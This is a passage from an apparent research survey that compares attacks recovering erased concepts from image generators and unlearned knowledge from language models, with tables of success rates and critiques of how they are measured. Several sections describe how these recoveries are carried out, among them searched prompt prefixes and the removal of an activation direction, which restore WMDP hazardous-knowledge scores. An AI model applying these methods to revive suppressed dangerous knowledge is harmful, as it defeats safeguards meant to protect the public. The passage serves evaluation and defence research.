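Aladawi and colleagues also tested Meta-Unlearning, an earlier defence that simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. It aims to make related harmless concepts degrade when someone tries to restore the erased one. Applied on top of ESD-u, it kept golf balls at or below 22.5% throughout, but Van Gogh returned at stage 7, with a peak of 35.2%. Meta-Unlearning took about two hours and more than 40 GB of graphics memory, compared with six minutes and 12 GB for the new method.

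### Tests by other teams

The table lists the results of attempts to recover the erased concept by people other than the method's developers. Most of these testers were promoting a rival method, so they had little reason to run the tested method at its best settings.

| Method | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RECE | Prompts | Van Gogh in 62–64% of cases (Xiang and colleagues) |
| RECE | Learned embeddings | Objects in 58.2% of images (Lu and colleagues) |
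| R.A.C.E | Learned embeddings | Still vulnerable (*SuMa*) |
| AdvUnlearn | Prompts | Van Gogh in 0–2% of cases (Xiang and colleagues) |
| AdvUnlearn | Learned embeddings | Van Gogh in 44% of cases (Xiang and colleagues) |
| STEREO | Learned embeddings | Objects in 6.3% of images (Lu and colleagues) |
| STEREO | Inversion without text | Van Gogh in 46% of cases (Xiang and colleagues) |
| Receler | Prompts | Churches in 36–56% of cases (Li and colleagues) |
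| Receler | Fine-tuning | No revival of Van Gogh or golf balls (Aladawi and colleagues) |
| Meta-Unlearning | Fine-tuning | Van Gogh returned, golf balls did not (Aladawi and colleagues) |
| AEGIS, VisualErase, DiMUM, Projected Gradient Unlearning | None in these comparisons | Only the developers' own results |

AdvUnlearn resisted recovery by prompts almost completely in Xiang and colleagues' tests, but in Li and colleagues' tests UnlearnDiffAtk recovered churches from it 58% of the time, only slightly less often than from ESD. Li's team applied every method to the U-Net to make the comparison uniform, although AdvUnlearn's developers recommend applying it to the text encoder. Li's result is therefore a poor guide to the recommended version.

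The evidence on STEREO conflicts too. Using the P4D attack, Xiang and colleagues never recovered Van Gogh's style from it, whereas Li and colleagues report recovering it in 48% of cases. Of the methods covered here, STEREO has still withstood the most text-based attacks by outside researchers. *SuMa* found that STEREO defends against learned embeddings but reduces image quality, which agrees with Lu and colleagues' tests.

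Li and colleagues probably copied some of their figures from Gong and colleagues, so those figures are not independent evidence. The two papers report the same Ring-A-Bell rates for nudity, to the second decimal place, on the original model, ESD, UCE and RECE. In Li and colleagues' Van Gogh results, RECE has the same rates as Forget-Me-Not under both P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, and Receler has the same rates as ESD, which may be a copying error.

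Receler has the best record against fine-tuning in independent tests, since George and colleagues also found little recovery. But its protection comes from added modules, which anyone who can edit the weights can delete. For this reason, Chatthee and colleagues exclude methods with removable parts from their comparison.

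## Why reported success rates differ and what recovery proves

Zhang and colleagues report that UnlearnDiffAtk, which puts a few tokens found by search in front of a prompt, made an ESD model produce nudity on 76.05% of their test prompts. In September 2026, Tae and colleagues ran the same attack on an ESD model as a baseline for CSR, their fine-tuning attack, and reported a success rate of 3.51%. Their percentages fit a test of 285 images, which would mean the model produced nudity in 10 images under the attack and 2 without it.

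On several other erased models, the rerun attack did worse than no attack at all. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 under two scoring rules. The strict rule counts only explicit nudity, and the permissive rule also counts bare armpits, bellies, feet and male chests. (EAP is an erasure method that looks for the concepts its edit would damage most and protects them.)

| Erased model | No attack, strict | UnlearnDiffAtk, strict | No attack, permissive | UnlearnDiffAtk, permissive |
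|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.70% | 3.51% | 9.12% | 16.84% |
| EraseAnything | 12.98% | 10.18% | 26.32% | 53.33% |
| Concept ablation | 10.53% | 0.00% | 24.21% | 46.67% |
| EAP | 1.75% | 0.00% | 7.37% | 20.00% |
| ConceptPrune | 23.86% | 16.49% | 36.14% | 46.67% |
| MACE | 1.75% | 6.67% | 9.47% | 6.67% |

For five of the six models, whether the attack helped or hurt depends on the scoring rule. The strangest result is for concept ablation. The attack raised the number of images that pass the permissive rule from 69 to 133, but the number of those showing explicit nudity fell from 30 to 0. The added tokens may have shifted the images towards half-dressed people, but a fault in the rerun could also explain these numbers.

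### Tracing the gap

Zhang and colleagues count prompts that already worked without the attack as successes, so their rate can never fall below the no-attack rate. Tae and colleagues score only the images from the attacked prompts, so an attack's score drops whenever its tokens spoil a prompt that used to work. An attack can therefore score below no attack by their count, but the difference in counting matters little for ESD. ESD had failed on 29 of Zhang's 142 prompts before the attack, and the attack succeeded on 79 of the other 113, or 70%.

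The choice of prompts matters more. Zhang and colleagues say they checked that the original model could produce the unwanted content from their prompts. Tae and colleagues took the 95 I2P prompts with a nudity score above 50%, and the original model produced explicit nudity in only 52.28% of the images. An attack that restored the original model perfectly would therefore score about 52% on their test. To allow for this, write E for the erased model's rate, A for its rate under attack and O for the original model's rate. The share of the lost ability that the attack restored is

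(A − E) / (O − E)

Zhang's figures give 70% with O at 100%. Tae's figures give 5% under the strict rule and 13% under the permissive rule, where the original model's rate is 69.47%.

Random seeds may also contribute to the difference. Zhang's team used the seed that I2P stores with each prompt. ESD failed on 20.42% of prompts with those seeds and on an average of 14.01% with other seeds. Tae's team seems to have made three images per prompt, which would require at least two new seeds.

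The detector can't be the main cause, because the gap is just as wide for Van Gogh's style, which doesn't involve nudity. Both teams used 50 prompts, the same 129-style classifier and the top-3 measure. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered the style from ESD for 76% of prompts in Zhang's test and for 8% in Tae's. The rates without an attack were 16% and 4%, so Tae's ESD model may have been harder to attack, or Tae's prompts may have been less suggestive of the style.

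Tae and colleagues ran the official UnlearnDiffAtk code on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but for FLUX.1-dev they had to rebuild the attack for a different text encoder and a different kind of prediction. Reimplementation therefore explains less of the difference in reported success rates on Stable Diffusion 1.4 than on FLUX.1-dev.

The remaining difference is the number of tries. UnlearnDiffAtk searches for new tokens for each prompt over 40 optimisation steps. Zhang and colleagues describe the 40 steps as a query budget, which suggests that the attack could generate an image at each step and count a success if any of them worked. Under that rule, a prompt with a 2% chance per image would succeed 55% of the time. Scoring only images from the final prompt would give 2%.

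Ring-A-Bell is a check on this explanation, because its search uses no images and so has no tries to choose among. Its developers reported a 35.8% success rate on ESD, also with 95 nudity prompts. Tae's rerun got 24.21% under the permissive rule, about two-thirds of the published rate, while the rerun of UnlearnDiffAtk got just over a fifth of its published rate.

Other teams' results are closer to Zhang's. Komaei Koma and colleagues, who were also promoting a rival attack, measured an average of 56.2% for UnlearnDiffAtk across five erasure methods. The VisualErase results for Van Gogh can't be counted as independent evidence, because their top-1 figures for ESD match Zhang's exactly with no attack, with P4D and with UnlearnDiffAtk, so Xiang and colleagues may have copied them. So 3.51% is probably a poor estimate of the success rate a persistent attacker could achieve against ESD. But if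 the 40-step explanation is right, 76.05% overstates how reliably any one adversarial prompt works.

### Scores that are not recovery rates

A recovery rate should be compared with the original model's rate, but several common scores don't include that comparison. Images generated with Concept Inversion contained more detected body parts than the original model's images (170.93 per type, compared with 99.75) because the learned word added a request for nudity to every prompt. A fair comparison would give the original model the same prompts with a word for nudity added.

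CSR's results have a similar problem. On FLUX.1-dev, its average strict score was 50.47%, over 2.5 times the original model's 19.65%. CSR's target exaggerates the concept, so the fine-tuned models produced nudity from many prompts for which the original did not. The choice of detector classes can hide this. For the same images from the ESD version of FLUX.1-dev, CSR's rate was 1.7 times the original model's under the strict rule but 0.94 times under the permissive rule. In one set of results that Tae's team inspected, 44 of 285 images passed only the permissive rule, and in 21 of those the detector had found only armpits.

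For styles, the choice between top-1 and top-3 scoring can change which erasure method looks more fragile. By top-1, UnlearnDiffAtk added about 65 percentage points to concept ablation's Van Gogh rate and 30 to ESD's. By top-3, it added 40 points to concept ablation's rate and 60 to ESD's. Top-3 scoring counts an image as a success even if the classifier ranks two other styles above the target. Top-1 scoring is stricter, but it can miss recovery entirely. The classifier never ranked Van Gogh or Picasso first for images from the unerased FLUX.1-dev, so even a perfect recovery of either style in that model would score zero.

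Cassette players show the same problem for objects. The classifier recognised them in only 32 of the original model's 500 images, so Concept Inversion's 97% recovery from ESD is based on 31 images.

Tae and colleagues deal with this by testing the original model first. They started with 30 concepts, made up of objects, abstract ideas and relationships, and dropped those that the original model could not draw recognisably. This left 23 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 21 for FLUX.1-dev. Their test is still strict, because a picture counts as a success only if the detector gives the right concept at least 90% of the probability among the ten in its category. A good picture of a tower would fail if the detector gave 15% to "building", which is in the same category.

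The original model's success rate without an attack is not always the right baseline either, because an attack can strengthen a concept that nobody erased, as UnlearnDiffAtk did with Van Gogh's style in the VisualErase tests. The best comparison runs the same attack on the original and erased models.

### Controls for learned embeddings

Even when a recovery is measured well, the concept may not have come from the erased model. The attacker always adds something, such as an embedding, starting noise or new weights, which may itself contain the concept. This objection is serious for learned embeddings, because Textual Inversion was designed to make a model draw something new.

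In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham's team used two experiments to address the objection that inversion might produce entirely new concepts. If it could, its success against erased models would be weak evidence about erasure. The question also mattered in practice, because filtering the training data would not stop such a method either.

In the first experiment, they ran Textual Inversion on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for four film characters. They estimated how common each character was by searching LAION-5B, a public collection of image–caption pairs, for similar pictures. Sonic and Miles Morales appeared many times and Gwen Stacy only a few times. Spider-Man 2099, who was in a film released after the dataset, did not appear at all. Inversion worked much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099 than for the other two.

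The second experiment used two small diffusion models trained from scratch on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. One was trained on all ten digits, and the other on every digit except 0. Textual Inversion produced worse 0s with the model trained without them.

Both results support the view that inversion depends on what the model has already learned. But the team presents them as sample pictures without scores, so they don't show how much worse inversion became. The film test compares only two characters with two others, and some characters may be harder to draw regardless of the training data. The MNIST test avoids that problem because it uses the same digit for both models. Its weakness is scale, since a zero is a simple loop and a model that can draw 6, 8 and 9 can already draw most of its parts.

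The comparison would be much more informative with a third MNIST model, trained on all ten digits and then edited to erase 0. The experimenters could run the same inversion on all three models. If the erased model's zeros were as good as the full model's, and the model trained without zeros did badly, the erased model must have kept the digit. If the erased model did no better than the model trained without zeros, any zeros it produced would have come from the inversion. Repeating the experiment with several digits and scoring the images with a classifier would show how much of a recovery rate to discount.

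Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered images, is the nearest full-scale substitute for a model that never saw the concept. Zhang and colleagues took adversarial prompts found against ESD and tried them on models treated with Forget-Me-Not. The prompts brought back nudity in 81.69% of cases when the underlying model was version 1.4, and in 39.44% when it was version 2.0. This suggests that success depends partly on the training data. The control is imperfect because filtering left some nudity in the data, and because version 2.0 uses a different text encoder from the one the prompts were optimised for.

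### Controls for starting noise

The objection is stronger for starting noise, because the tester begins with the finished picture and works backwards to 16,384 numbers that reproduce it. Rusanovsky and colleagues answer it partly by defining a model as remembering a concept if it can generate it, whether it learned the concept in training or produces it by generalising. On that definition, a model that had never seen a church but could assemble one would remember churches. Their test can therefore show that an erased model can draw a church, which is a weaker claim than that it kept what it had learned about churches.

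They also require the noise to be likely, but their likelihood score depends only on the sum of the squared numbers, not on their arrangement. If every number inside the silhouette of a church were set to 1 and every number outside it to −1, the squares would add up to 16,384, the average for random noise. The grid would get the same score as typical noise, although the church's outline would be visible in it. Inverted noise need not look like this, but a good score doesn't rule it out.

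The study includes two controls, the original model tested on the same pictures and ordinary photographs of other things, and both give similar scores. These show that erasure made the pictures hardly any harder to reach, but not that a model without the concept would have difficulty reaching them, which the test assumes. Inverting a handwritten 0 with the MNIST model that never saw one would easily check this assumption. If the inverted noise were just as likely and the copy just as accurate, the test would provide no evidence about memory.

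### Controls for changed weights

Fine-tuning can add more information about the concept than either of the other routes. On FLUX.1-dev, CSR adjusts about 2.5 billion weights and uses the original model at every step as a reference for what the concept should look like. Tae and colleagues' results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 rise steadily from 11.93% after 125 training steps to 32.98% after 500. Either recovering the erased concept or learning it anew could produce this rise.

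To tell whether training recovered a concept or taught it anew, researchers need to run the same training on a model that never had the concept. If the erased model relearns Van Gogh's style in 100 steps and the other model needs 1,000, the erased model had kept something useful, even if no prompt could reach it. Retraining a model without the concept is practical for small image classifiers, like those of Siddiqui and colleagues. For Stable Diffusion, it takes less compute to run the attack on a style or object that appeared after the training data was collected, as with Spider-Man 2099, though it is difficult to find one that is as hard to learn as the erased concept.

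A CSR strength of 1 is a better test of what the erased model kept than the default of 3, because it does not exaggerate the concept. At a strength of 1, the strict score on Stable Diffusion was 17.89%, about a third of the original model's score. The default nearly doubled the erased model's score.

The objection is much weaker against concept resurgence, where the training pictures do not show the erased concept, but a control would still help for styles.

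Whether the source of a recovered image matters depends on what the publisher claimed. A working attack refutes the claim that users can't get Van Gogh pictures from the model, wherever the style came from. But if the publisher claims to have deleted something, such as a person's likeness, whether the attack refutes that claim depends on where the recovered image came from.

### Attackers who already have the original model

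P4D, CSR and the version of reversed ESD that works all use the original model. Tae and colleagues acknowledge that CSR is "not an erased-model-only attack" and that it applies to models whose unerased version is public. But anyone with the original model can already use it to make Van Gogh pictures, in less time than the attack takes. Tae and colleagues also present CSR's ability to work without outside pictures of the concept as an advantage. For a style like Van Gogh's, an image search would easily supply those pictures, while CSR instead requires the original model, which makes the attack unnecessary.

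One exception is someone who has improved the erased model since its release, for instance by training it on a house style, and wants both the improvements and the erased concept. The results of these attacks are of limited use to a company that releases only the erased version of a private model, because outsiders could not run them. The relevant tests there are learned embeddings, UnlearnDiffAtk and fine-tuning on unrelated pictures, which need only the erased weights and some pictures.

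One defence of attacks that use the original model is that they measure what erasure removed, and that comparing the original and erased models is the best way to do this. This is a good defence of P4D, which uses the original model only to guide a search for text. The erased model's weights stay fixed, so whatever the original model contributes has to fit into a short prompt. The defence is weaker for CSR, which trains the original model's predictions into the erased model's weights.

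## Released image models outside the laboratory

The teams that developed the first erasure methods published erased copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which other researchers could then attack. Companies have relied mainly on filtering the training data, though at least one now also suppresses concepts in the finished model.

### Weights, code and the first recoveries

Gandikota and colleagues offered seven ESD models for download, one with nudity erased and six with a style erased. A demo on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, made others available. Bau Lab's *Erasing-Concepts-In-Diffusion* contains ten files, three for objects (cars, French horns and garbage trucks) and seven for artists. The object files are 3.44 GB each, the size of the whole U-Net. The 176 MB style files most likely hold only the cross-attention layers that ESD-x changes.

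Kumari and colleagues released code, data and models for concept ablation. Their demo also let users train and save their own ablated models, with settings chosen for speed. At least the code was public for the remaining methods, since Pham's team used it wherever they found no released model.

| Method | What the developers released | First published recovery | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD (March 2023) | Weights, code and a demo | August 2023, Concept Inversion | Learned embedding |
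| Concept ablation (March 2023) | Weights, code, data and a demo | Late 2023 at the latest, Concept Inversion | Learned embedding |
| Forget-Me-Not (2023) | Code at least | Late 2023 at the latest, Concept Inversion | Learned embedding |
| Selective Amnesia (2023) | Code at least | Late 2023 at the latest, Concept Inversion | Learned embedding |
| UCE (2023) | Code at least | Late 2023 at the latest, Concept Inversion | Learned embedding |
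| Safe Latent Diffusion (2022) | Code at least (the method changes no weights) | Late 2023 at the latest, Concept Inversion | Learned embedding, with a changed objective |

Most of the dates are vague because Pham's team published in August 2023 but a later version of their paper covers methods up to 19 September. P4D followed in September and UnlearnDiffAtk in October. Both searched for text prompts that recovered concepts ESD had erased. Zhang and colleagues came across P4D while writing the UnlearnDiffAtk paper, so the two teams had developed similar attacks separately.

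The five months between ESD and Concept Inversion are a poor measure of how hard the recovery was. They mostly reflect how long it took someone to try Textual Inversion, the technique behind Concept Inversion, on erased models and write up the results. Textual Inversion was older than ESD, and Gandikota and colleagues cite it in their paper as a way of teaching a model new subjects. The Forget-Me-Not team had also pointed out that users could recover a concept with a learned embedding.

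Later erasure methods were often published together with the results of attacks on them. RECE's developers, for example, tested it against P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell and published the results with the method. They could do this because the attacks' developers had also released their code.

Released weights also remove a common doubt about attack results, because different teams can test the same erased model. When researchers have to train the model themselves, a successful attack may only show that they trained it badly. Differences in training probably explain the conflicting results for Forget-Me-Not.

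*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* describes the nudity-erased model that Pham's team downloaded as ESD-x, but the download list labels it ESD-u. If the paper is right, the team attacked the variant that ESD's developers did not recommend for erasing nudity.

Researchers now share erased models more systematically. The Hugging Face user siyich has collected about 165 GB of erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Unlearned (concept-erased) diffusion checkpoints*, for testing attacks and defences. The collection covers 12 methods, including ESD, MACE, STEREO and RECE, and concepts such as Van Gogh's style, churches and tench. The collectors did not train the models.

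### Public benchmarks

No team seems to have challenged outsiders to recover a concept from its model. The notes released with the ESD weights explain how to load them and generate images. Gandikota and colleagues call the method "not easy to circumvent because it modifies weights" on their project page, which links to material from a conference held two months after Concept Inversion appeared.

The closest thing to a standing test was a leaderboard for erased models that the UnlearnDiffAtk group, from Michigan State University and Intel, put on Intel's Hugging Face page. DamonDemon (2024) revised the leaderboard's nudity results on 17 June 2024 in a change titled *Update assets/nudity.csv*. DamonDemon is the username of Yimeng Zhang, the first author of the UnlearnDiffAtk paper, according to Zhang's Hugging Face profile.

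The leaderboard does not seem to have drawn a large audience. Intel's page had seven likes. OPTML Group's own copy, *UnlearnDiffAtk-Unlearned-DM-Benchmark*, had one like and was in sleep mode, which Hugging Face uses for apps that nobody has opened for a while.

A leaderboard built around one attack favors models that resist that attack. AdvUnlearn would do well on such a leaderboard, although learned embeddings can still recover an erased style from its models.

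Other public benchmarks mainly measure how erasure affects the rest of the model. Members of the same group, OPTML Group, built *UnlearnCanvas*, which scores how well an erased model still draws other concepts, both in the target's domain (other styles, if the target is a style) and in other domains. It also records image quality, running time, memory and storage. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier evaluations for checking little beyond whether the target is gone and the images still look good.

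REAL Lab Imperial's *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard* offers nine standard metrics and one codebase for running different methods on the same Stable Diffusion base. Its developers built it because teams test their methods with different datasets, metrics and settings, which makes the results hard to compare. The conflicting results for UnlearnDiffAtk on ESD suggest they are right.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

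Stability AI tried to limit unwanted images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 by filtering the model's training data. According to its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company took a subset of the LAION-5B image collection and removed adult content with a filter from LAION, the organisation that assembled the collection. It also replaced OpenAI's CLIP text encoder with OpenCLIP, which LAION had developed.

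Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, gave his reasons on Discord. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes him as saying that an open model can't safely contain both children and sexual content, so one of them had to be removed. He also said that removing something from a trained model is difficult and adding it is much easier. He made these comments in late 2022, a few months before the first erasure papers.

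Many users objected, and some called the change censorship. One community planned a crowdfunding campaign for models without restrictions. Mostaque answered that people could fine-tune the model on anything they wanted, and compared it to a pizza base that others would add toppings to. The filter was therefore never meant to stop people who could train the model further.

Users also found that naming a well-known illustrator no longer produced that illustrator's style. Fortune (2022) reported that the option to ask for images in the style of a particular artist was gone. The headline of Whiddington (2022), *A Top A.I. Art Generator’s Latest Version Prohibits Mimicking Work*, describes this as a ban. Mostaque denied that the company had removed artists' works or restricted their names. He attributed the change to the new text encoder, saying that OpenAI's training data had contained many artists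 and celebrities and LAION's did not.

If Mostaque was right, the new model had lost some artists' styles even though no one had erased them. The artists' pictures could still have been in the U-Net's training data, but the encoder no longer gave their names a useful embedding. Concept erasure that changes only the response to text has much the same effect. A test with a learned embedding could have shown whether the model could still produce the styles, but reports from the time describe only the results of typing names.

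The change of encoder also complicates the ESD paper's comparison of erasure with retraining on filtered data. Gandikota and colleagues conclude that erasure works better because ESD-u cut nudity detections by 83%, while version 2.0 cut them by 48%. But version 2.0 differed from 1.4 in its encoder as well as its data, and the comparison used ordinary prompts, on which erasure does best.

In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), Stability AI admits that the filter also "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Some of version 2.0's drop in nudity may therefore come from its weakness at drawing people in general.

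Version 2.1 came out a few weeks after 2.0. Stability AI loosened the filter so that it wrongly rejected fewer pictures, then fine-tuned version 2.0 on the resulting larger dataset. The company says the new model draws anatomy, hands and artistic styles better, and that many old prompts work again. These improvements don't show that version 2.0 had kept any of these abilities, because the new training data may have taught them.

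Stability AI loosened its filter after customers complained about the damage it caused. Erasure methods face the same tradeoff, because removing a concept can damage neighbouring ones. In the model card for version 2.1, Stability AI says only that the remaining filtering "partially" mitigates the adult, violent and sexual content in LAION-5B.

### Suppressing concepts before release

Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models, describes a process much closer to concept erasure in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026). The company says it first filters sexual material out of its training data. It then fine-tunes the trained model in several rounds to suppress certain concepts, so that users can't produce sexual images of children or nonconsensual intimate images of real people. It does not say which fine-tuning method it uses.

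Black Forest Labs hired an outside firm, Cinder, to attack the models before each of its five FLUX.2 open-weight releases. Cinder's testers used direct requests, disguised wording and edits to uploaded pictures, and human labellers judged the results. The full comparison covers about 3,800 prompts and includes other companies' models. The company reports that the fine-tuning reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions, and that its models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models.

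These are relative figures, so they don't show how often the released models still fail. A 90% reduction would leave 8 failures per 100 prompts if an earlier version had failed on 80, and 2 if it had failed on 20. The company also chose the tester and published the results itself. But human labellers avoid the detector problems that distort many academic results, and testing several versions during development separates the effects of fine-tuning and data filtering. Few academic studies of erasure can do this, because they start from a model that somebody else trained.

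The larger gap is in the threat model, because Cinder's testers could only write prompts and upload pictures, while anyone who downloads the weights can also learn embeddings and train the model further. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the evaluation could not directly measure robustness to fine-tuning. It expects its safeguards to raise the skill, data and computing power that an attacker needs, but reports no experiment to test this.

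Fine-tuning is a common use of such models. Hugging Face's page for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* lists 65 adapters, 26 fine-tuned versions, and 320,657 downloads in one month. Most of these adapters probably have harmless purposes, but because of concept resurgence, even users who don't want forbidden content might weaken its suppression by fine-tuning.

FLUX.2 is also a better test of erasure than the academic models in one respect, because the company approved only the final, fine-tuned version for release and outsiders do not have the original model. If the company named a harmless concept that it had suppressed, outside researchers could still try to recover it with the attacks that need only the released weights.

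The company also relies on measures outside the weights. The licence for FLUX.2 [dev] requires users to run filters or review images by hand, and the company says it may check known deployers at random. These rules can work against a business with a public address, but they do much less against a private user, who can delete the filter code, as happened with the first Stable Diffusion. Gandikota and colleagues cite an August 2022 tutorial on removing that model's filter, published the same month the model was released.

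Outsiders can't yet run such tests on FLUX 3, the newest model from Black Forest Labs. It went on the EU market on 16 July 2026, according to the company's training-data summary (Black Forest Labs, 2026). VentureBeat reported that the model came without downloadable weights and that the company planned to release open-weight versions later in the year.

### What ordinary use can show

Nobody has published a count of attempts to recover suppressed concepts from released image models. Black Forest Labs says it looks for misuse and sends takedown requests to websites, but it does not report how many. Such a number would still miss people who fine-tune a model at home and share nothing.

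No controlled comparison has measured the effect of suppression in public use. A developer would have to release two versions of a model that differ only in the suppression, then track what users do with each. The release of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did not isolate suppression, although it is sometimes treated as such an experiment. The training-data filter, the text encoder and the model's reputation all changed together, and version 1.4 remained available.

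The erased research models seem to have had few users outside research. The ESD demo had 48 likes and was showing a runtime error about a year after the team added its files, while FLUX.2 [dev] has about 1,700 likes. Hugging Face shows no download figure for siyich's collection, which does not mean it had no downloads, and the ESD team's site publishes no download count. The evidence for limited use is thin, but none of it suggests wider use.

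Ordinary users would have little reason to recover Van Gogh's style from an ESD model while the original model is free to download, so the lack of reports of them doing so is no evidence that the erasure would have held.

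## The same tests on language models

A language model learns facts by being trained to predict the next token in text that contains them. Unlearning tries to remove some of those facts from a trained model, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Researchers have attacked unlearned models in much the same ways as erased image models, and the attacks still work in 2026. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, with enough further training, the knowledge came back after every unlearning method in its comparison. Models trained without the material have resisted these attacks for much longer.

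### How unlearning works

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss on a text. Gradient ascent raises the loss on a collection called the forget set, which makes the model worse at predicting those texts. Pushed too far, it damages everything else, as it did when Kumari and colleagues tried it on images. Gradient difference therefore adds normal training on a second collection, the retain set:

loss = −loss(forget) + α · loss(retain)

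Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler relative that treats the forgotten texts as answers to avoid.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's activations instead of its predictions. It picks one layer and a fixed random vector u. Writing h for the layer's activations and h₀ for the original model's, it minimises

‖h(forget text) − s·u‖² + α · ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

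where s is a large scaling factor. When the model reads something on the forbidden topic, this layer sends noise to the later ones. Otherwise the layer behaves as before. RMU therefore depends on the model still recognising the topic, which gives an attacker something to interfere with.

Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, who had worked on ESD, adapted its idea to text in Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, use two short introductions to a passage x. One, c₋, presents its writer as an expert on the topic, and the other, c₊, as a novice. The desired distribution is proportional to

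P(x) · [P(x|c₊) / P(x|c₋)]^η

so the model should prefer words that a novice would write. Suppose the original model continues "A golf ball's surface is covered in" with "dimples" 60% of the time and "paint" 40%. As an expert it says "dimples" 80% of the time, and as a novice 10%. With η = 1, the weights are 0.6 × 0.1/0.8 = 0.075 for "dimples" and 0.4 × 0.9/0.2 = 1.8 for "paint", which makes the probability of "dimples" 4%. ESD does the same with noise predictions, except that an empty prompt takes the novice's place. ELM stores the change in a LoRA adapter on the early layers and adds a loss that preserves the model's predictions on other texts.

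The overview in *K-Bench* (2026) includes methods that filter a model's inputs or outputs without changing its weights. Like negative prompts, these filters protect a model only when its operator runs it.

### Scoring on WMDP

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU and the test that most later studies use. WMDP includes 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity, which ask for background facts as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Each has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Testers usually take the option letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, so a refusal can't hide an answer. They use a second test, MMLU, which covers general subjects, to check what the unlearning damaged.

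On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, ELM reduced the biology score from 64.4% to 29.7%, and RMU reduced it to 30.5%. MMLU fell from 58.5% to 56.6% with ELM and to 57.5% with RMU. RMU looked much worse on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the ELM paper, where it lowered the biology score only to 46.2%. A later study co-authored by Gandikota used RMU to lower the score to 26% on the same model, so the earlier figure probably reflects poor settings.

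Low WMDP scores also need careful interpretation. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. If an attack raises an unlearned model's score from 30% to 46%, the model may have recovered only the ability to exploit patterns like answer length.

### Learned embeddings

The language-model counterpart of Concept Inversion keeps the weights fixed and learns vectors to place after a question. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (*Soft Prompt Threats*, 2024) trained these vectors to make the model begin its reply with an agreeable phrase that did not contain the answer. They attacked a public version of Llama-2-7B that its developers had trained to forget Harry Potter, and they used 55 questions about the books.

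The original model answered 34.5% of the questions correctly and the unlearned one 3.6%. The best attack raised the unlearned model's score to 30.9%, or 17 questions compared with the original's 19. It used only one added vector, and longer attacks did worse.

Schwinn and colleagues also trained a single vector on a quarter of the questions and tested it on the rest, where it scored 28.6%. The vector can't contain the answers to questions it wasn't trained on, so it is better evidence of retained knowledge than an embedding learned from pictures of Van Gogh's work.

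However, the attack's score counts a question as correct if any of several attempts is right, while the original model's 34.5% comes from one attempt. Sampling 100 answers per question from the unlearned model without the learned vector gave 27.8%, so the vector added little beyond repeated sampling. Random retries also explained much of UnlearnDiffAtk's success on images.

The team also used TOFU, a benchmark in which researchers teach a model about invented authors and then make it forget them. After gradient ascent, the attack raised the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.28 to at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1.

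### Searched prompts and changed activations

*REBEL* (2026) describes an evolutionary search for prompts that recover unlearned facts from a model. On a set of TOFU questions, the search recovered more than fixed prompts did for all seven unlearning methods tested. Asking the same questions many times recovered little, with 1.75% of the answers leaking from an RMU model. On a sample of 100 WMDP biology questions, the search also recovered answers from models that had scored near chance.

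A search that fits a new prompt to each question might steer the model to the right answer even if the model lacks the knowledge. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) avoided this by looking for one prefix that works on every question. They searched on only six questions, which the original Zephyr-7B had answered correctly and the unlearned model had not. The usual token search adds text after the question, and earlier studies had found it ineffective against RMU. They put the text before the question to keep the topic from triggering the noise.

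They ran the same tests on RMU, NPO, and a model trained only to avoid answering such questions, as in ordinary safety training. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.4%.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from the middle layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Searched prefix | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
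| Removing selected weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Removing a direction from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

The prefix restored 70% of the score lost to RMU and 47% of the score lost to NPO. The direction to remove at each layer was the difference between the average activations of the original and unlearned models on the same texts. Removing that one direction per layer returned the RMU model to the original's score without changing any weights. A handful of directions, the same for every question, can't hold the answers to more than a thousand questions, so the RMU model must have kept those answers. Pruning 0.9% of its weights also restored most of the lost score.

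NPO resisted all five attacks better than refusal training did, which the team takes as a sign of deeper unlearning. Its best scores under attack, between 45% and 47%, are about the same as the longest-answer trick's, so NPO may have removed more than the table suggests. But NPO also damaged the model more than RMU did. MMLU fell from 58.1% to 52.1% with NPO and to 57.1% with RMU.

An attacker who recovers a model's multiple-choice accuracy may still not get useful text from it. RMU models produce gibberish on the unlearned topic, and the prefixes with the best test scores did not always restore normal conversation. Other prefixes did restore it, but the model's answers were often wrong and overconfident.

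### Fine-tuning

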